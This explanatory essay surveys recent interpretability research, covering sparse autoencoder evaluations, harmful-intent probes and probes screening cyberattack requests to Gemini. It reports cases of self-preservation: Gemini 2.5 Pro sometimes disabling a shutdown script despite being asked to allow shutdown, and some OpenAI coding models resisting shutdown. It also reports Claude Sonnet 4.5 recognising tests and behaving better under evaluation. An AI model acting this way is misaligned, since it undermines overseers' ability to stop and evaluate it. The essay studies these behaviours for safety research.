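In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues raised a more general challenge in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first tested SAEs on artificial data, so they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They made 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, generated each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents as directions. As in real models, some directions appeared far more often than others.

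The first version of the paper reported that the SAEs captured 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the true directions, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions. A later revision gives 7–9% for three of the four types of SAE, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, and 43% for the fourth, TopK, which lets a fixed number of latents fire each time. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions. The rarest appeared in only about three samples per million, so some failures were to be expected. But in a simpler test where all directions were equally common, another type, BatchTopK, still recovered only 3 of 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

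For real language models, whose true features are unknown, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they had restricted. One had a frozen decoder, so its dictionary directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights determined what each latent responded to. In a "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary directions could move only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

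The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a concept such as a text's sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

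| SAE | Variation captured | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

In another test, one language model described each latent based on passages that activated it, and a second model used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were about 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

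Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random versions "match" trained SAEs. Their headline comparison takes the best random version for each measure, and no single version does well on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE, which comes closest, isn't very random either, since a 37-degree turn in 2,304 dimensions leaves plenty of room for learning. Across all their models and layers, fully trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Their results do show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts, because a largely random dictionary can score nearly as well. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

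The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They trained their own SAEs and did not test DeepMind's. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Related work has mostly supported the criticism. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used more realistic artificial data, with correlated and hierarchical concepts, and also found that good reconstruction doesn't ensure good latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited the field's standard test suite, advised researchers to stop using two of its measures, and found the others noisier than the field had assumed.

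The latents for known and unknown names have stronger evidence behind them than a benchmark score, because intervening on them changed the model's behavior. But Ferrando and colleagues compared their chosen latents with ten picked at random. A harder test would be to find the best latent in an equally large random dictionary and check whether it could also control refusals.

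## The 2025 reassessment and the turn to simpler tools

In March 2025, almost a year before Korznikov and colleagues published their sanity checks, DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. With no ground truth to check SAEs against, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped with a task people already wanted done. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something new possible, or at least come close to the best existing method.

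### Detecting harmful intent

The team chose to detect when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied, so the detector had to judge the request and not the reply. The team recorded activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 prompts from other collections formed an out-of-distribution test. They included harmful requests disguised in ways that the training prompts were not, as well as harmless requests that looked alarming.

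Smith and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

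An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 latents could fit the training prompts and do well on similar ones, but it lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution test.

The team suspected that the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope might have missed concepts that matter in conversation, because even those made for chat models were trained on ordinary text. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap, and training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked about as well.

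Some of the loss seems to have come from information that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. For the original SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution test. The missing part of the activations therefore contains information about harmful intent, and that information matters most when the prompts are unfamiliar.

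### Why the team had predicted the opposite

A linear probe can put some weight on every activation in a layer, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in the training data. The team had expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to avoid this. If harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and an SAE gives each of these its own latent, a few latents should capture the real signal without the accidental patterns.

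Both kinds of probe did nearly perfectly on new prompts similar to those they were trained on, so neither had merely memorised its examples. The latent-based probes must have relied more on patterns that hold in one collection of prompts but not in others. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, perhaps because it depends on the labellers' judgment, although it is then odd that a linear probe generalises so well. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or accidental patterns may have their own latents, in which case a short list of latents is as likely to include them as the real signal.

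They guess that several of these are true at once. Which ones are true matters, because better training might fix a dictionary that is missing concepts, but it wouldn't help if useful categories such as harmful intent don't correspond to a few concepts.

SAEs did have one success. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmless set included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe benefited from this correction, since it would presumably have learned to rely on question marks too.

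In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs more broadly, across many datasets. They chose conditions that make probing difficult, where readable latents might help: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did best on some datasets. But choosing the best method after seeing the results proves little, so the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods would improve the combined result. They found no combination that did so consistently. Simpler methods also matched SAEs at finding flaws in datasets, for instance by looking up the passages that most strongly activate a linear probe.

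Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, worked on both studies, so the second isn't fully independent of the first. Researchers at Anthropic found some contrary evidence. When they took each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from taking the highest value, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

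### What the team decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but not enough alone to justify the change. They also cited negative results from other groups that had used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods.

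The DeepMind researchers suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and they were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders. However, they did not abandon SAEs or advise everyone else to do so. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws.

They came to distinguish looking for something known from discovering something unexpected. A researcher who wants to detect harmful intent can collect examples and train a probe. Researchers who don't know what a model represents can't collect examples of it, but a dictionary of latents can suggest where to look. For example, training the SAE produced the latents for known and unknown names without anyone having to specify that distinction in advance.

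### The pragmatic vision

By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Nanda no longer hoped that mechanistic interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. At the start of December, he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind described the approach they would take instead, which they called "pragmatic interpretability". They said they were disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including their own, and judged that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. They added that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting over many steps and reasoning at length.

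Their main remedy is the proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a larger safety goal. For example, if the goal is to discover whether a future model has hidden aims, one team can train a hidden aim into a current model and another can try to find it. For much of 2024, DeepMind's researchers had instead judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of latents. The researchers came to regard this as a serious mistake, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful.

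The other rule is to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and to develop something more complicated only when these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on one set of tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the reverse of the additions that Ferrando and colleagues made to Gemma. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs offered no improvement on this method. The direction might also have carried something related to misbehaviour itself, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misaligned behaviour. DeepMind's team considers this unlikely but worth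 checking.

DeepMind researchers explained one case of apparent self-preservation by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing access to its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a simulated computer terminal. It learned that it would be shut down if it requested the next problem, and it could find and disable the script that would do this. It sometimes disabled the script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the instruction to finish the problems took priority over the instruction to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

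The changed prompt makes the explanation convincing, since a model's account of its own reasoning could be wrong. Some models may still have other reasons to resist. The research group Palisade later found that a few of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. But for Gemini, the experiment answered the practical question. It was the kind of hypothesis-driven test that Hassabis and his co-authors had asked for in 2017, though it didn't use their tools. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that much of what they now propose isn't mechanistic interpretability.

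Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call this kind of investigation model forensics. They also explain why DeepMind's safety researchers trust written reasoning as much as they do. Models often give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning on easy tasks, which they could solve without writing anything down. On hard tasks they need the written steps to succeed, so those steps should contain the information a monitor needs.

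### The case for understanding everything

One reader objected to the change of course on grounds that extend beyond SAEs. He argued that important scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to foresee. Newton, for example, could not have justified mechanics by predicting what people would build with it. The reader concluded that researchers who must link their work to a practical goal before starting will rarely discover anything deep. He also thought that much of AI safety research was no longer even meant to produce a real understanding of intelligence, though he considered pragmatic interpretability better than most of that work.

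Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and argues that it is far from dead. He says that knowing a network's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening when something looks wrong, and that researchers have kept finding simpler circuits (small sets of connected parts that carry out a task) that describe networks more faithfully.

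DeepMind's team had anticipated much of this. It conceded that curiosity-driven work might produce the biggest breakthroughs, that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do, and that part of the field should continue to pursue it. Its claim was about what the next researcher should work on. Because interpretability attracts people who enjoy beautiful explanations, the team expected the field to do too much open-ended research and too little testing. It recommended exploring freely for a limited period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction or task that would show whether the insight is real. Researchers could continue exploring after that, but the team wanted this to be a deliberate choice.

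The evidence from 2025 doesn't settle this dispute. The harmful-intent test shows that one popular tool did worse than a simpler one at a task the simpler one does extremely well. It can't show that a full account of a network is impossible or would be useless, and two weeks is a short time in which to judge a basic science. The test does count against assuming, without checking along the way, that better reconstruction will lead to better tools.

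### Probes inside Gemini

Simple tools did reach a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are difficult to identify because a request from someone defending a network can closely resemble one from someone attacking it.

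If Google used another language model to check every prompt, the cost of running Gemini might double. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as that check because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes.

The near-perfect linear probe of 2025 proved inadequate. The simplest design calculates a score for each token and averages the scores. In the team's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, such as requests with several code repositories attached. The earlier experiment hadn't revealed this weakness, partly because the researchers had saved time by avoiding long additions to the prompts.

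The arithmetic explains the failure. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so the probe reports nothing. Kramár and colleagues' chosen design instead averages over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result:

score = max over all runs of (average score within the run)

In the example, the best run scores 5 and the probe detects the attack. The real version also passes the activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token, so it is no longer a linear probe. It missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts. Designs of this kind can also raise false alarms, because a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a passage that looks suspicious. One variant raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts.

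To compare methods, the team combined missed attacks and false alarms into a single weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and a detector that constantly interrupted normal users would be useless. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the checker and 6.18% for the averaging probe. On these figures the probes beat only the smallest of the three Gemini models tested, although the paper elsewhere describes them as outperforming language models.

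The best results came from using both. The combined system has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack.
- If it falls between them, a language model decides.

Most prompts are easy, so only a small share reach the expensive model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the system had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. These methods do little to stop attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

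This is the clearest case of DeepMind's research on activations entering everyday use, but the application is narrow. Google uses probes to screen the prompts people send to a finished model. A probe can flag a prompt as a likely attack, but it doesn't show how Gemini recognises one.

### From activations to behaviour

Evidence that such analysis also shapes how Google builds Gemini is harder to find. The interpretability team published several updates in mid-2026 that concern development, but they mostly compare models' behavior rather than their internals.

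Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examines which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related habits. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text and gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. They left out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. On tests of refusals, cheating and behaviour in moral dilemmas, these models were remarkably similar to the finished products. The team had expected otherwise, and now plans to intervene at the SFT stage. At least for Gemini, this is the sort of finding about successful learning that Hassabis and his colleagues hoped for in their 2017 review, but it came from training models differently and testing them, without recording any units.

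The team also built "diffing agents", AI systems that question two models and look for systematic differences in their answers. According to Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, one agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline details when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Another found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. The agents see only the models' answers, and they can miss differences. When they compared Gemma with a version trained to assume that its user is a woman, they reported several real differences but not that one.

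SAEs can also compare models, by showing which latents become more or less active. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences works about as well. Nanda and Arthur Conmy, another member of DeepMind's team, co-wrote the paper. Shah and Farquhar report that diffing agents have already helped several projects that try to improve the alignment of Gemini models. In their summary of two years of work, the probes are the only example of research on model internals reaching production. The summary gives no case in which something found in a model's activations led Google to train Gemini differently.

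They still expect to need internal tools again, because much of the team's current practice depends on models that reason in readable words, and some newer designs don't. Google's DiffusionGemma produces text through many rounds of revision, passing both words and lists of numbers from each round to the next. If researchers can't interpret those numbers, the model could do a lot of reasoning that no one can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines this risk, and Shah and Farquhar describe preparing for such models as a key goal of their interpretability work.
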